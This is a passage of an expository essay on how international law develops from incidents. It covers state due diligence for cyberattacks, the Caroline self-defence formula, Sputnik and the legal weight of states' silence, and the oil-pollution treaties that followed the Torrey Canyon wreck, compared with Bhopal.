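Under the 1949 test, B must prove beyond reasonable doubt that A knew. B probably can't prove this for the first three days, because A kept no watch on the company's servers. It might succeed if A's intelligence service turned out to have been monitoring them. From Thursday, A knows and, like Albania, does nothing.

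A standard of constructive knowledge could put A in breach earlier. Norway says that a state is more likely to meet the "should have known" test if the attackers used publicly known and easily detected malware. If security companies had been publishing the servers' addresses for months, A arguably should have known before Monday. If the gang had written sophisticated new malware, A probably could not have known until B told it. New Zealand would count only what A actually knew.

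Rule 6 also requires a certain level of harm, which closed hospitals should meet and a flood of spam would not. The gang's location makes no difference, and Norway treats remote use of a state's infrastructure the same as local use. The Netherlands says it could ask another country to shut down servers used in an attack like this, whether or not any state was behind it.

Under norm 13(c), A should have acknowledged B's notice and done what it reasonably could. If it did not, B has a political complaint but no legal claim based on the norm. If the duty is binding, B can demand reparation and take countermeasures. These are non-forcible acts that would otherwise be illegal, such as suspending a treaty obligation to A. France adds that a failure of due diligence does not justify using force.

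In a similar example, Austria considers it a violation if a state knows of a criminal group on its territory, receives notice that the group has encrypted another country's foreign ministry files, and refuses to investigate. Even the United States says that a state "must take reasonable steps" once another state has notified it. From Thursday onwards, governments largely agree on what A has to do and disagree mainly about what B may do if A refuses.

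### Networks without lookouts

Albania lost the case because it watched its waters so closely that it must have known about the minelaying. Its lookouts had a clear view of the narrow channel, and laying the mines took hours. A state can more easily miss a cyberattack, because private companies run most computer networks and an attack can be hard to tell from ordinary traffic. Governments on both sides of the debate agree that states need not monitor everything. Israel objects on related grounds to borrowing rules from environmental law, because a state usually controls or at least oversees the source of environmental harm, such as a power plant.

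The minefield model may even give states a reason to stay ignorant. If Albania had posted no lookouts, the court could hardly have inferred that it knew about the mines. By the same logic, a government is safer if it doesn't inspect its networks carefully, because inspection creates evidence against it.

The reply is that the lookouts were only evidence of knowledge, and other evidence can replace them. B's notice on Thursday has the same effect as the lookout's report at 1 p.m. on October 22. In both cases the state then knew enough to act and did not. A standard of constructive knowledge would also cover some governments that avoid finding out. Norway asks what a state would have learned in the normal course of events. Austria expects every state to have minimum technical capacity, but not to monitor its networks constantly. The African Union would decide case by case, based on the information,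 skills and money available to the state.

This reply works well for an attack that lasts for days, but less well for one that ends within minutes, or for an AI agent (an AI system that pursues a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or code) that passes through several countries' networks before anyone notices. Albania had almost two hours to warn the ships, but in these cases the state would find out too late to do anything except prevent the next attack. Its responsibility for the first attack would have to depend on what it should have known beforehand. The 1949 judgment gives little guidance on this question, and Ireland observed in 2023 that states seem to lack a shared understanding of it.

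## The Caroline, Sputnik and what states leave unsaid

Few disputes between governments reach a court, as *Corfu Channel* did. Usually foreign ministries exchange notes, or one government complains and the other doesn't answer, or nobody complains at all. Lawyers still treat these exchanges, and even the silences, as evidence of what the law is. The International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018) restate the usual requirement that a customary rule rest on a general practice that states accept as law. They list diplomatic correspondence among the forms of evidence for that acceptance, along with a failure to react under certain conditions.

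The best-known letters concern a steamer that a British-Canadian party burned in 1837. The best-known silence followed the launch of the first satellite.

### A steamer on the Niagara River

In late 1837 rebels against British rule in Canada, most of them Americans, occupied Navy Island in the Niagara River. The *Caroline*, a privately owned American steamer of 45 tons, brought them men and munitions. On the night of December 29, Canadian militia under British authority crossed to Schlosser, on the New York shore, and set the ship on fire. She went over Niagara Falls. *Docking the Caroline* (Green, 2006) reports that the raid killed at least one American. Some accounts say a cabin boy called Little Billy also died, but the crew did not mention his death in their sworn statements.

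President Van Buren called the raid an outrage, and his Secretary of State, John Forsyth, demanded redress. Henry Fox, the British minister in Washington, replied in February 1838 that "the necessity of self-defense and self-preservation" justified the raid. Andrew Stevenson, the American minister in London, told the Foreign Secretary, Lord Palmerston, that such a necessity had to be "imminent and extreme" and that British forces had faced no imminent danger. Palmerston took more than three years to answer.

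In *The 'Caroline' Affair in the Evolving International Law of Self-Defense*, a review of a history by the Canadian law professor Craig Forcese, Waxman (2018) argues that the affair would probably have had no such influence on the law if Forsyth and Fox had settled it quickly. Waxman calls the two men diplomatic mediocrities. They had still not settled it in November 1840, when New York arrested Alexander McLeod, a British subject, and charged him with murder during the raid. Britain protested that the raid was an official act, so New York could not hold one man personally responsible for it. The US government agreed, but it had no legal power to stop a state prosecution. In the autumn of 1841 General Winfield Scott put the risk of another war with Britain at 50%, a figure that Forcese thinks may be much too high. A jury then acquitted McLeod.

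### What each side conceded

Daniel Webster had by then replaced Forsyth. On April 24, 1841, with McLeod still awaiting trial, Webster wrote to Fox to set out what Britain would have to prove. The need for the raid had to have been "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Britain would also have to show that the raiders did "nothing unreasonable or excessive", because an act justified by necessity must go no further than the necessity requires.

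Webster then applied these demands to the steamer and did not believe Britain could meet them. Britain had to show that warning the people on board would have been useless or impracticable, that the raiders could not have waited for daylight or tried to separate the innocent from the guilty, and that seizing the ship would not have been enough.

In July 1842 Webster sent the same passage to Lord Ashburton, Britain's envoy for settling its disputes with the United States. Ashburton replied the next day that the two governments were "perfectly agreed as to the general principles" and repeated Webster's phrase more than once. He then argued that the facts of the raid met the test as fully as those of any similar case in history. He also expressed regret that Britain had not explained itself and apologised at the time. Webster accepted this, and the United States dropped the matter.

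Britain therefore accepted Webster's test but did not admit failing it, and mainly regretted its own slowness. The United States gave up its demand for redress and accepted that a state may, in an extreme case, send armed men into a country with which it is at peace. Neither government had to admit that it had been wrong about the steamer, which made the agreement easy for both to accept. This also made Webster's sentence easy to reuse, since people could quote it without taking a side on the raid.

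### How the formula spread

For decades governments hardly needed the formula, because they could lawfully go to war. Forcese, in *Banning War*, a chapter of his book *Destroying the Caroline* (2018), calls self-defence a "minor sideshow" in that era. He describes how the Caroline, at first one example of self-defence within a vague and wider right of self-preservation, became the standard one. The American lawyer John Bassett Moore included the case in his digest of international law in 1906. In 1938 the British lawyer Robert Jennings wrote that the case had changed self-defence from a political excuse into a legal doctrine. By then most states had renounced war in the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, and their lawyers had to work out which uses of force were still allowed.

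The International Military Tribunal at Nuremberg used Webster's formula in 1946. Britain and the United States, which had exchanged the letters containing it, were two of the four governments that supplied the judges. German defendants argued that Germany had invaded Norway in April 1940 to forestall an Allied landing there. The tribunal quoted Webster's words from Moore's digest as the test for preventive action on foreign territory, although he had written them about a night raid on a private ship. It found that no landing had been imminent when Germany made its plans.

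Since 1945 governments have cited the formula much less than lawyers have. Green searched United Nations records for it and found only a few examples. Ghana quoted it during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, Israel cited the Caroline after its 1976 raid to free hostages at Entebbe airport in Uganda, and Iraq did so in its war with Iran in 1980. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osiraq nuclear reactor in 1981, Uganda and Sierra Leone used the precedent against Israel, which replied that it did not apply.

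Scholars have reported some uses of the Caroline formula that did not happen. Reisman, the Yale lawyer who proposed the study of incidents, wrote that the United States had invoked it for its 1998 strikes on Sudan and Afghanistan. Green checked the American letter justifying the strikes and found only general claims about necessity and proportionality. He also found that the ICJ had never cited the Caroline in a judgment, even in the Nicaragua case, which it had to decide on customary law; only a dissenting judge mentioned it.

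On the other hand, every state in Green's study that claimed self-defence accepted, at least in words, that its force had to be necessary and proportionate. Both requirements are in Webster's letter, but states apply them more loosely than he did. Britain took 23 days to respond to Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982, and losing the islands would not have threatened Britain's survival. The United States waited almost a month after the attacks of September 11, 2001 to use force in Afghanistan. Both states had plenty of time to deliberate, and most governments accepted both responses as self-defence.

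### Objections to the letters

Occelli's *"Sinking" the Caroline* (2003) denies that the formula is customary law. One of her arguments is that Ashburton accepted the formula as a diplomatic concession to calm a dangerous quarrel. Green replies that all state practice has political motives, and that if such motives disqualified it, there would be no customary law.

A better objection is that Webster's test did not describe how states behaved, including the United States. In 1807 Britain bombarded Copenhagen because Napoleon might use the Danish fleet. A decade later American troops entered Spanish Florida, and their government called it self-defence. Neither action would have met Webster's test. The letters also had little effect on what states did afterwards. In 1923 Italy bombed and occupied Corfu in response to an assassination, and the ambassadors who dealt with the dispute did not condemn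 Italy's actions.

*The Other Carolines* (Opinio Juris, 2020) criticises the method of inferring general law from the correspondence over a single incident. It asks what future historians would make of today's law if they knew only the letters, memoranda and tweets that the United States and Iran published about the American killing of the Iranian general Qassim Soleimani in 2020. Two governments in a bitter dispute are a poor sample of the world's states, and this was just as true in 1842, when Webster and Ashburton spoke only for the United States and Britain.

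Green accepts that letters between two states could not by themselves bind all the others. But he thinks other states could still turn the letters' words into law by accepting them later, so he looks at what states have done since 1945. He concludes that necessity and proportionality are law but the Caroline formula is not. He would keep the case as a guide to a confusing subject and thinks it influenced the modern rules, though he admits that nobody can measure this influence with certainty because governments rarely mention the case.

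### The argument over imminence

Lawyers cite the Caroline most often on anticipatory self-defence, the use of force before an enemy's attack has begun. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Governments that claim a right to strike earlier usually say the attack must at least be imminent, and lawyers trace this condition to Webster's word "instant".

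Forcese points out, however, that the attack on Canada had already begun. Navy Island was Canadian soil, so the rebels who occupied it were invaders, and they had been shelling the Canadian shore and boats on the river. In *The Merits of the Case*, Forcese quotes Robert Phillimore, an English lawyer who defended the raid on this ground in 1842. *The case of Alexander McLeod* found at least two later writers who wrongly put the island on the American side of the border, and an authority on international law who wrongly ran the border through it.

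Forcese calls the use of the Caroline in debates on anticipatory self-defence "astonishing". Waxman agrees and says he made the same mistake in his own earlier work. In his 2019 review of *Destroying the Caroline*, Green finds the argument strong, with two qualifications. The steamer was tied up for the night, so one could still say that one attack had ended and the next had not begun. More importantly, the formula may now stand independently of the incident, in which case the facts of 1837 no longer matter. Forcese himself describes the Caroline as a "meme", an idea that replicates itself.

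Green is right about the formula, because customary law depends on what states accept, not on whether their history is accurate. But the point also means that the Caroline can't serve as an example of a lawful strike against a mere threat. Any such example has to come from later practice, which offers little encouragement. When Israel bombed the Osiraq reactor in 1981, it conceded that no nuclear attack was about to happen. It argued that the threat was imminent in another sense, because it would soon be unable to destroy the reactor. Almost every government condemned the bombing. Ireland, China and some others objected that the threat to Israel was not imminent, while Brazil, Pakistan and the Soviet Union said that no threat could justify the use of force.

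The US government has since tried to loosen the condition. Its 2002 National Security Strategy called for adapting the concept of an imminent threat to new enemies, even where the time and place of an attack were uncertain. Most states that responded rejected this. In 2016 Brian Egan, the State Department's chief lawyer, gave his own account of imminence. According to Just Security's *The Egan speech and the Bush Doctrine*, Jack Goldsmith, a former US government lawyer, called Egan's account virtually equivalent to the 2002 doctrine, while Daniel Bethlehem, a former British government lawyer, saw a big difference.

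The same question came up when Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and again with the strikes on Iran in 2026. In April 2026 Thomas Oakley, a retired US military lawyer, defended the formula in the Lieber Institute's *Through the Looking Glass, Again* (2026). He thinks that critics misread it as a test of imminence when it is really a test of necessity. On his reading, a state must show that

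- an enemy has threatened or committed an armed attack, or something tantamount to one,
- the alternatives to force have failed or are impracticable, and
- competent intelligence indicates that force is required now.

A state could therefore strike an enemy that was not about to attack, if the enemy would soon be too strong to stop. Oakley says at least one state recently alluded to this reasoning as its legal basis for a campaign. He doesn't name the state, though his examples of stalled talks and weapons-grade material fit the dispute over Iran.

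Oakley is right that Webster cared about alternatives to force, since much of the letter is a list of them. However, those alternatives were to wait for daylight or to seize the ship, which are choices for a single night. A government that watches a weapons programme for years has many chances to deliberate. Oakley's argument is also close to the one Israel made in 1981, which other governments had a clear opportunity to accept and did not. It may be sensible policy, but it is hard to find in Webster's letter or in what most states have said since.

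Another part of the correspondence fits the facts of 1837 better. Sir George Arthur, a British official, wrote in 1838 that the American authorities "were either unable or unwilling" to prevent aggression against Canada. Governments that attack armed groups in other countries, as several did against Islamic State, now use almost the same words. Whether this is a lawful ground for force is still disputed, but the raid on the *Caroline* is at least an example of the situation they describe.

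### Sputnik crosses every border

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on October 4, 1957. *NASA's Origins & the Dawn of the Space Age*, an official history, notes that the satellite had passed over the United States twice, unnoticed, before Radio Moscow announced the launch. It circled the Earth about every 96 minutes and flew over most of the world's countries. The Soviet Union had not asked any of them for permission, but according to NASA, none made a diplomatic protest.

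States agreed that each had complete and exclusive sovereignty over the airspace above its territory, as the 1944 Chicago Convention on civil aviation stated. But they had never agreed how high that airspace went. If it had no upper limit, Sputnik violated the sovereignty of dozens of states every day.

The American government had its own reasons not to complain, because it wanted to photograph the Soviet Union from orbit, and that would be much easier if no country could claim the space above it. In 1955 President Eisenhower had proposed "Open Skies", under which each country would let the other's planes inspect its territory, and Soviet leaders had refused. That year a National Security Council paper supported a small scientific satellite, partly as a test of the "freedom of space". Washington then kept its satellite programme separate from its military rockets so that it would remain an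 international scientific project. Both countries announced that they would launch satellites during the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide research programme that began in July 1957.

The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik. Four days later, Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defence, told Eisenhower that the Russians had done the United States "a good turn, unintentionally", by establishing the freedom of international space. Eisenhower then asked about a reconnaissance satellite. According to a record published by the Eisenhower Foundation, Quarles also said that Sputnik had shown satellite overflight to be feasible, which might weaken later Soviet objections to it.

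The Soviet Union treated aircraft differently from satellites. On May 1, 1960, it shot down an American U-2 spy plane flying about 20 kilometres above the Urals. It protested, complained to the UN Security Council and put the pilot on trial, and a summit in Paris collapsed. The American government said it needed to guard against surprise attack, but it claimed no legal right to fly there, and Eisenhower stopped the flights. By August an American satellite was photographing the Soviet Union from orbit.

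The Soviet Union objected for a time to satellites spying on it, but not to their passing over its territory. In 1962 it proposed that the United Nations declare gathering intelligence from space incompatible with the peaceful aims of space exploration. It dropped the idea the following year, by which time it had spy satellites of its own.

Moscow couldn't shoot down the first U-2s that flew over its territory in 1956, but it still sent Washington a written protest. Its inability to shoot down satellites therefore can't be the only reason it chose not to object to their passage.

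### When silence counts

The International Law Commission's Conclusion 10(3) gives the modern test. States' failure to react to a practice over time may be evidence that they accept it as law, provided that they were in a position to react and the circumstances called for some reaction. According to the Commission's commentary, a state is in a position to react only if it knew or must have known of the practice and had enough time and ability to respond.

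This is related to acquiescence, in which one state's silence counts as its consent to another state's claim. Conclusion 10(3) instead uses the silence of many states as evidence of what states in general believe the law to be.

It is easy to show that other governments knew about Sputnik, because the Soviet Union announced the launch and amateurs all over the world picked up the satellite's radio signal. Governments were much less sure what had happened in the case of Stuxnet, a covert cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme, so their silence about it is weaker evidence that they accepted it.

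Most governments were also able to react, since a protest takes only a letter. But much of Africa was still under colonial rule in 1957 and had no foreign ministries. Critics of Conclusion 10(3) similarly worried that today's poorer states may lack the means to follow and answer everything richer states do.

It is harder to say whether the circumstances called for a reaction. A government that thought its sovereignty extended into orbit should have protested, so silence would be good evidence that a government thought otherwise if it had formed a view, but many probably had not. Sputnik did no damage, it was part of a scientific programme that dozens of countries had joined, and a complaint would have looked petty. The silence of October 1957 was therefore weak evidence by itself. The evidence became stronger over the next few years, when satellites began to do things that governments had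 good reason to dislike and states still did not claim that the satellites were trespassing.

Governments also began to put the rule in writing. In December 1961 the UN General Assembly unanimously commended to states the principles that outer space is free for all states to explore and use, and that none may appropriate it. In December 1963 the Assembly unanimously adopted a declaration that repeated these principles and added others, such as liability for damage that space objects cause. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 then made the main principles binding on the states that joined it. None of these texts defines where outer space begins, and states still have not agreed on an altitude.

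### Did the law change instantly?

In 1965 the lawyer Bin Cheng asked whether the General Assembly's resolutions on space had created "instant" customary law. He reasoned that customary law rests on what states accept as law, and that practice matters only as evidence of this acceptance. If all states declare together that they accept a rule, it could in theory form in a day, without any wait for practice.

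The idea of instant customary law is attractive for a new technology because it may be unclear whose practice would count as general. Only two countries could launch satellites in the early years. But the idea conflicts with the usual requirement that states both follow a rule in practice and accept it as law, which the ICJ upheld in its 1969 judgment on the North Sea seabed. A General Assembly vote is also doubtful evidence of acceptance, because delegates know that resolutions generally don't bind them and may vote for things they would never sign as a treaty. The 1963 declaration states only that states "should be guided by" its principles. Cheng himself put "instant" in quotation marks in his title and ended it with a question mark.

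Manfred Lachs, a Polish judge who had chaired the UN's legal negotiations on space, offered a less radical explanation in his dissent in the 1969 case. He argued that the first satellites had circled above other states without objection, and that the freedom to do this had become law in a remarkably short time. This account fits the events better than Cheng's theory does. Although only two states were launching satellites, nearly all took part in the practice by letting them pass overhead without complaint. By the end of 1963 that practice was six years old, which was quick for customary law but not instant, and the resolutions confirmed what states were already doing.

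The most serious protest came in December 1976, when eight equatorial countries, including Colombia, Indonesia and Kenya, issued the Bogotá Declaration. They claimed sovereignty over parts of the geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, where a satellite stays above the same spot on Earth. They argued that the 1967 treaty could not settle the orbit's status because it did not define outer space. Under the declaration, anyone who wanted to keep a satellite above one of these countries would need that country's permission.

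Satellites had been using the orbit since 1964, some of the eight states had already joined the treaty, and other governments rejected the claim. Lateness is not a complete answer to the claim, because four of the eight, Congo, Kenya, Uganda and Zaire, were still colonies when Sputnik flew in 1957, and nobody can fairly hold their silence then against them. The claim was also narrower than it first appears. The declaration said that the signatories did not object to satellites passing over them in other orbits, which is all that Sputnik had done.

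## Torrey Canyon and why some disasters produce treaties

Governments took almost ten years after Sputnik to write a binding treaty on outer space. After the oil tanker *Torrey Canyon* hit a reef off Cornwall in March 1967, they wrote two treaties in less than three years. Disasters that killed thousands of people have led to no comparable treaty, so the amount of damage does not explain the speed. Political scientists have studied what else a treaty requires.

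### Focusing events

A focusing event is a sudden, visible disaster that moves a problem to the top of lawmakers' agenda. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) traces the term to a 1984 book by the American political scientist John Kingdon. He described policymaking as three largely independent "streams". In one, problems compete for officials' attention; in another, experts work on solutions; and in the third, political conditions such as elections and the public mood make some solutions acceptable and others not. A new policy has its best chance when all three streams come together, a moment Kingdon called a window.

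A disaster draws attention to a problem, but it doesn't supply a solution, and the attention soon fades. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes the strongest proposals as thoroughly thought out, technically viable and easy to implement. Few people can write one from scratch in the weeks after a disaster. A proposal also needs an influential sponsor to press for it while officials are still paying attention.

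Thomas Birkland made Kingdon's idea easier to test. His 1997 definition covers events that are sudden and fairly rare, do harm or reveal a possible harm, and affect a particular place or community. Policymakers and the public must also learn of the event at almost the same time. Birkland called these "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell in advance which will have much effect. By contrast, Glaus, Gavilano and Ingold (2024), in *Under which conditions do extreme events support a paradigm shift*, count a shock as a focusing event only if it leads to major policy change, so under their definition no focusing event can fail to change policy.

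According to DeLeo and colleagues, sudden and severe events tend to have more effect, but the effect also depends on how people explain the cause, because the explanation narrows the range of solutions. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) found that interest groups often try to expand or contain an issue after an event.

### The wreck and the bombing

The *Torrey Canyon* was 297 metres long, and a Japanese shipyard had rebuilt her to double her capacity. She belonged to a Bermudian company, flew the Liberian flag, had an Italian crew and was carrying oil for British Petroleum (BP) from Kuwait to Wales. The Australian judge Rares explains in *Ships that Changed the Law* (2017) that her captain had to catch a high tide on March 18 or wait about a week for the next one. Currents had pushed the ship off course overnight. The captain tried to steer past the Seven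 Stones reef, but he had left the autopilot on and disengaged it too late.

About 30,000 tons of crude oil escaped almost at once. Cedre's *Torrey Canyon*, a page from a French centre that studies water pollution, puts the total spill at 121,000 tonnes, the entire cargo. Within twelve hours, the British navy began spraying the slick with highly toxic chemicals that were called detergents. ITOPF's *TORREY CANYON, United Kingdom, 1967* reports that scientists later linked much of the environmental damage to these chemicals.

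For ten days the British government left the ship to its owners and their Dutch salvage experts. A navy minister said the government clearly had "no responsibility in law" for what had happened. The ship broke in two on Easter Monday. The next day British aircraft dropped petrol, napalm and 28 tonnes of bombs, about a quarter of which missed. A high tide put out the fire, so the aircraft resumed bombing the following morning. Oil eventually reached 120 miles of the Cornish coast and 50 miles of the French coast.

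### Two gaps in the law

MarineLink's *Today in Maritime History* calls the bombing a radical decision because the wreck lay outside Britain's territorial sea, which then extended only three miles. On the high seas, only the state whose flag a ship flies normally has authority over it, so it was unclear whether a coastal state could destroy a foreign ship there to protect its beaches.

No government protested against the bombing. The International Law Commission later cited it as an example of necessity, a plea that excuses an otherwise unlawful act if nothing else could avert a grave and imminent peril. But the lack of protest is weak evidence of what states thought the law allowed in general. Salvage had failed, the ship was worthless, and Liberia, the flag state, had nothing to gain from a complaint. A flag state might react differently if a coastal state bombed a tanker that could still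 be saved.

The other gap concerned compensation. Britain had trouble finding a court in which to sue, because the *Torrey Canyon* had sunk and her owner was in Bermuda. In July 1967 her sister ship *Lake Palourde* called at Singapore, where a court officer boarded with a British government lawyer and arrested her. The owner's insurer put up a bond of $8.4 million to free the ship. French officials chased her in a launch but failed to catch her, and France did not arrest her until a year later, in Rotterdam.

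English law also required claimants to prove fault. In the 1950s the town of Southport sued after a small tanker ran aground and its captain discharged 400 tons of oil to save the ship and crew. The House of Lords ruled against the town because it had not proved negligence. Fault was easier to show for the *Torrey Canyon*. A Liberian inquiry blamed only the captain's negligence, according to *International Maritime Conventions Volume III*. But an English court could limit the owner's liability to about £1.75 million, roughly a quarter of what Britain and France wanted.

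When a man who leased an English island claimed for damage to its wildlife, the owner's lawyers raised another defence, that the British bombing had released most of the oil. Rares says nearly all of it had leaked out before the bombing, but anyone who sued would have had to argue the point. Britain and France settled for £3 million in November 1969, less than half of their claim.

### Britain finds a sponsor's role

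Before the settlement, Britain sought new rules through the Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organisation (IMCO), the United Nations shipping agency now called the International Maritime Organization (IMO). In a note to IMCO, Britain argued that the law neglected countries that had no interest in a ship or its cargo but whose territory might suffer from an accident. IMCO met in May 1967, two months after the grounding, and drew up 21 proposals for study. According to Infomarine's *Flashback in maritime history*, these included compulsory insurance and liability without negligence.

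IMCO set up a legal committee to draft a treaty, and the Comité Maritime International, an association of maritime lawyers, prepared its own draft. Rares repeats a story that two of the association's members, Bill Birch Reynardson and Lord Devlin, wrote what became the liability convention in Devlin's kitchen. The story comes from a tribute to Birch Reynardson, so it may give the two men too much credit. Devlin did know the problem well, having ruled against Southport as a trial judge. He remarked then that it might seem unreasonable for shipowners not to pay automatically, but that any change was up to Parliament.

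Most of the parts of an oil treaty existed when the Torrey Canyon hit the reef, though nobody had a finished one ready. Treaties of the early 1960s on nuclear accidents made one operator strictly liable (liable without proof of fault), required insurance and capped the amount of liability. Some national associations of maritime lawyers objected that strict liability was "foreign to the law of the sea" and that oil was not exceptionally dangerous in the way nuclear material was. Strict liability became one of the most disputed points at the conference in Brussels, which adopted both conventions on November 29, 1969.

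### When a coastal state may intervene

The *International Convention Relating to Intervention on the High Seas* lets a coastal state take necessary measures against a foreign ship on the high seas if four conditions are met:

- there has been a maritime casualty, such as a collision or stranding,
- oil pollution from it threatens the state's coast or related interests, which include fishing, tourism and wildlife,
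- the danger is "grave and imminent", and
- one can reasonably expect major harmful consequences.

The state must first consult other affected states, especially the flag state, and notify any owners it knows of. It may also ask independent experts for advice. In extreme urgency it can skip these steps. Its measures must be proportionate to the damage, taking into account how likely the damage is, how likely the measures are to work and what harm they may cause. If the state goes further than reasonably necessary, it must pay for the damage caused by the excess.

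Under these rules, Britain would have had to consult Liberia before bombing the ship, since it had ten days to do so, but it could probably still have gone ahead. The convention settled that a right to intervene exists, but it sets no threshold for "grave" or "major". A government that wants to know how much oil justifies intervention can still do little more than compare its case with the *Torrey Canyon*.

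### Who pays, and up to what limit

The other treaty, the *International Convention on Civil Liability for Oil Pollution Damage*, makes the ship's registered owner liable, and claimants don't have to prove fault. The owner escapes liability only by proving one of a few exceptions, such as that the damage resulted from war or an irresistible natural phenomenon, or entirely from a third party's sabotage or a government's failure to maintain a lighthouse. A court may reduce a victim's compensation if the victim was negligent.

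In return, the owner's liability is capped at 2,000 francs per ton of the ship's tonnage, up to 210 million francs. These francs were units of gold rather than French money, and 210 million of them were worth about $14 million at the official gold price of the time. An owner who was personally at fault loses this cap, but a captain's negligence does not count as the owner's personal fault.

The convention also dealt with the problem of finding a defendant. Any ship carrying more than 2,000 tons of oil as cargo must have insurance and a certificate to prove it. A victim can sue the insurer directly in the courts of the country where the damage occurred, without waiting for a sister ship to come into port. Other member states must enforce the judgment.

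The treaty written in response to the wreck would not by itself have covered the cost of the spill. It would have capped liability for the *Torrey Canyon*, which had a net tonnage of 48,437, at a little over 97 million francs, or about $6.5 million. The spill reportedly cost the British and French governments more than $16 million.

Governments knew the limit on shipowners' liability was low, so in 1971 they agreed on a second convention, under which the oil industry pays into an international fund that tops up what the shipowner owes. They have since raised the limits repeatedly. Rares quotes two Australian law professors, Nicholas Gaskell and Craig Forrest, who observe that each major disaster seems to show that the existing limits are too low. Strict liability has lasted much better than the limits, and later IMO conventions on oil pollution from ships have all adopted it.

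### What the 1969 definitions missed

The liability convention defines a ship as a seagoing vessel "actually carrying oil in bulk as cargo", which describes the *Torrey Canyon* when it ran aground. This definition excludes an empty tanker on its way to collect cargo and a freighter carrying thousands of tons of heavy oil as its own fuel. "Oil" means persistent oil, such as crude, which evaporates and breaks up slowly, so the treaty does not cover a cargo of petrol. The drafters went a little beyond the accident by including a laden tanker's fuel and whale oil.

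The intervention convention is less closely modelled on the wreck. It covers seagoing vessels of any type, and its definition of oil includes ordinary diesel. But it applies only to oil, so a state could not rely on it when a ship's chemical cargo threatened its coast.

Limiting strict liability to laden tankers matched the accident, but it probably also made the rule easier to accept. Strict liability was a major concession for shipowners, and the lawyers who opposed it feared that it would upset the whole of maritime law. Governments later needed separate treaties to cover what the narrow definitions had left out.

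| Later instrument | What it added | In force |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 protocol to the intervention convention | Substances other than oil | 1983 |
| 1992 protocol to the liability convention | Some empty tankers, and the cost of averting a spill that never happens | 1996 |
| 2001 Bunkers Convention | Fuel oil from ships other than tankers | 2008 |
| 1996 convention on hazardous and noxious substances (HNS), revised in 2010 | Chemicals, liquefied gas and non-persistent oil carried as cargo | Due November 29, 2027 |

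The last of these has taken by far the longest. Governments failed to agree on a treaty for hazardous cargoes in 1984, and the version they adopted in 1996 never attracted enough members. According to IMO's *HNS treaty to enter into force in 2027*, the revised version could take effect only once at least twelve states had joined, including four with large merchant fleets, and had reported a total of at least 40 million tonnes of the relevant cargo a year. Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden brought the number to twelve in April 2026. The treaty's website, HNS Convention (2026), then announced the date in the table, which is more than sixty years after the *Torrey Canyon* sank.

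The delay has practical consequences. In March 2025 a container ship hit an anchored tanker full of jet fuel in the North Sea. Jet fuel is not a persistent oil, so neither the 1969 liability convention nor its 1992 successor covered the cargo.

### Bhopal

On the night of December 2, 1984, a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked methyl isocyanate, a highly poisonous gas. The leak killed thousands of people, whereas the wreck of the *Torrey Canyon* had killed one, a Dutch salvage captain. The Bhopal leak meets every part of Birkland's definition of a potential focusing event. It also raised a legal problem similar to that of the *Torrey Canyon*. The American company Union Carbide owned just over half of the Indian firm that ran the plant, and it was unclear whether a parent company had to pay for a disaster at its subsidiary.

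India sued Union Carbide in New York over the Bhopal gas leak, but in 1986 the judge sent the case to the Indian courts. In 1989 the company settled for $470 million, although India had claimed more than $3 billion. No court ever gave a final ruling on the parent company's liability, and states have not resolved the question by treaty since.

The most important difference between Bhopal and the *Torrey Canyon* is probably that the gas stayed in India. The Indian government had full authority over the plant and could change its own law, which it did with an environmental protection act in 1986. Britain couldn't legislate for Liberian tankers on the high seas, so it needed a treaty. When fallout from Chernobyl crossed borders in 1986, governments agreed on new treaties within months.

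The sponsors were also different. Britain was both a victim of the oil spill and a leading shipping nation, with the insurers and maritime lawyers to make a new scheme work. A treaty on parent companies would mainly have imposed costs on firms from rich countries, whose governments had good reason to contain the issue. The United Nations had been negotiating a code of conduct for multinational companies since the 1970s, but the talks ended without agreement in the early 1990s.

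Bhopal had some influence on international rules. In 1993 the International Labour Organization, the UN's agency for workers' rights, adopted a convention on preventing major industrial accidents. It requires safety reports and emergency plans but does not cover compensation. India has joined it and the United States has not. A separate European convention of 1992 deals with industrial accidents whose effects cross borders, so it would not have covered Bhopal. According to UN Today, current work under the European convention deals with the safety of mine waste and accidents set off by floods.

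But harm across a border is not enough to produce a treaty. In 2009 an oil well at Australia's Montara platform leaked for weeks. Indonesia complained that the oil had reached its waters and asked IMO's legal committee for an international treaty on liability for offshore drilling. The committee preferred to leave the matter to agreements between neighbours. This is easier to justify for a platform than for a tanker, because a platform stays in one place and threatens only a few coasts, while a tanker may be wrecked almost anywhere.

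### How often disasters change law

Most disasters lead to little policy change. DeLeo and colleagues report that many bring a burst of attention but no new policy, and that a single event is less likely to create an opportunity for change than several in succession. Even when a new law passes, it may only give more money to existing programmes.

The broadest test, *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021), covers natural hazards in 85 countries and uses governments' ratings of their own progress in reducing disaster risk between 2007 and 2015. Sixty-three countries reported improvement. But countries that had suffered more frequent or more severe disasters than usual improved no more than the others, and if anything slightly less. Governments may overrate their own progress, and eight years is a short period, but the result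 is still hard to reconcile with the idea that a bad enough disaster forces reform.

*Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts* looked at votes in the US Congress after five disasters, including Bhopal and the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska. On average, representatives were less likely to vote for the bills connected with these disasters. But some of the bills might never have reached a vote without the disasters, so this doesn't show that the disasters made legislation harder. The *Exxon Valdez* spill ended a long deadlock over the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. With its own law in place, the United States then stayed out of the revised international scheme, so a disaster can also lead a country to stay out of a treaty.

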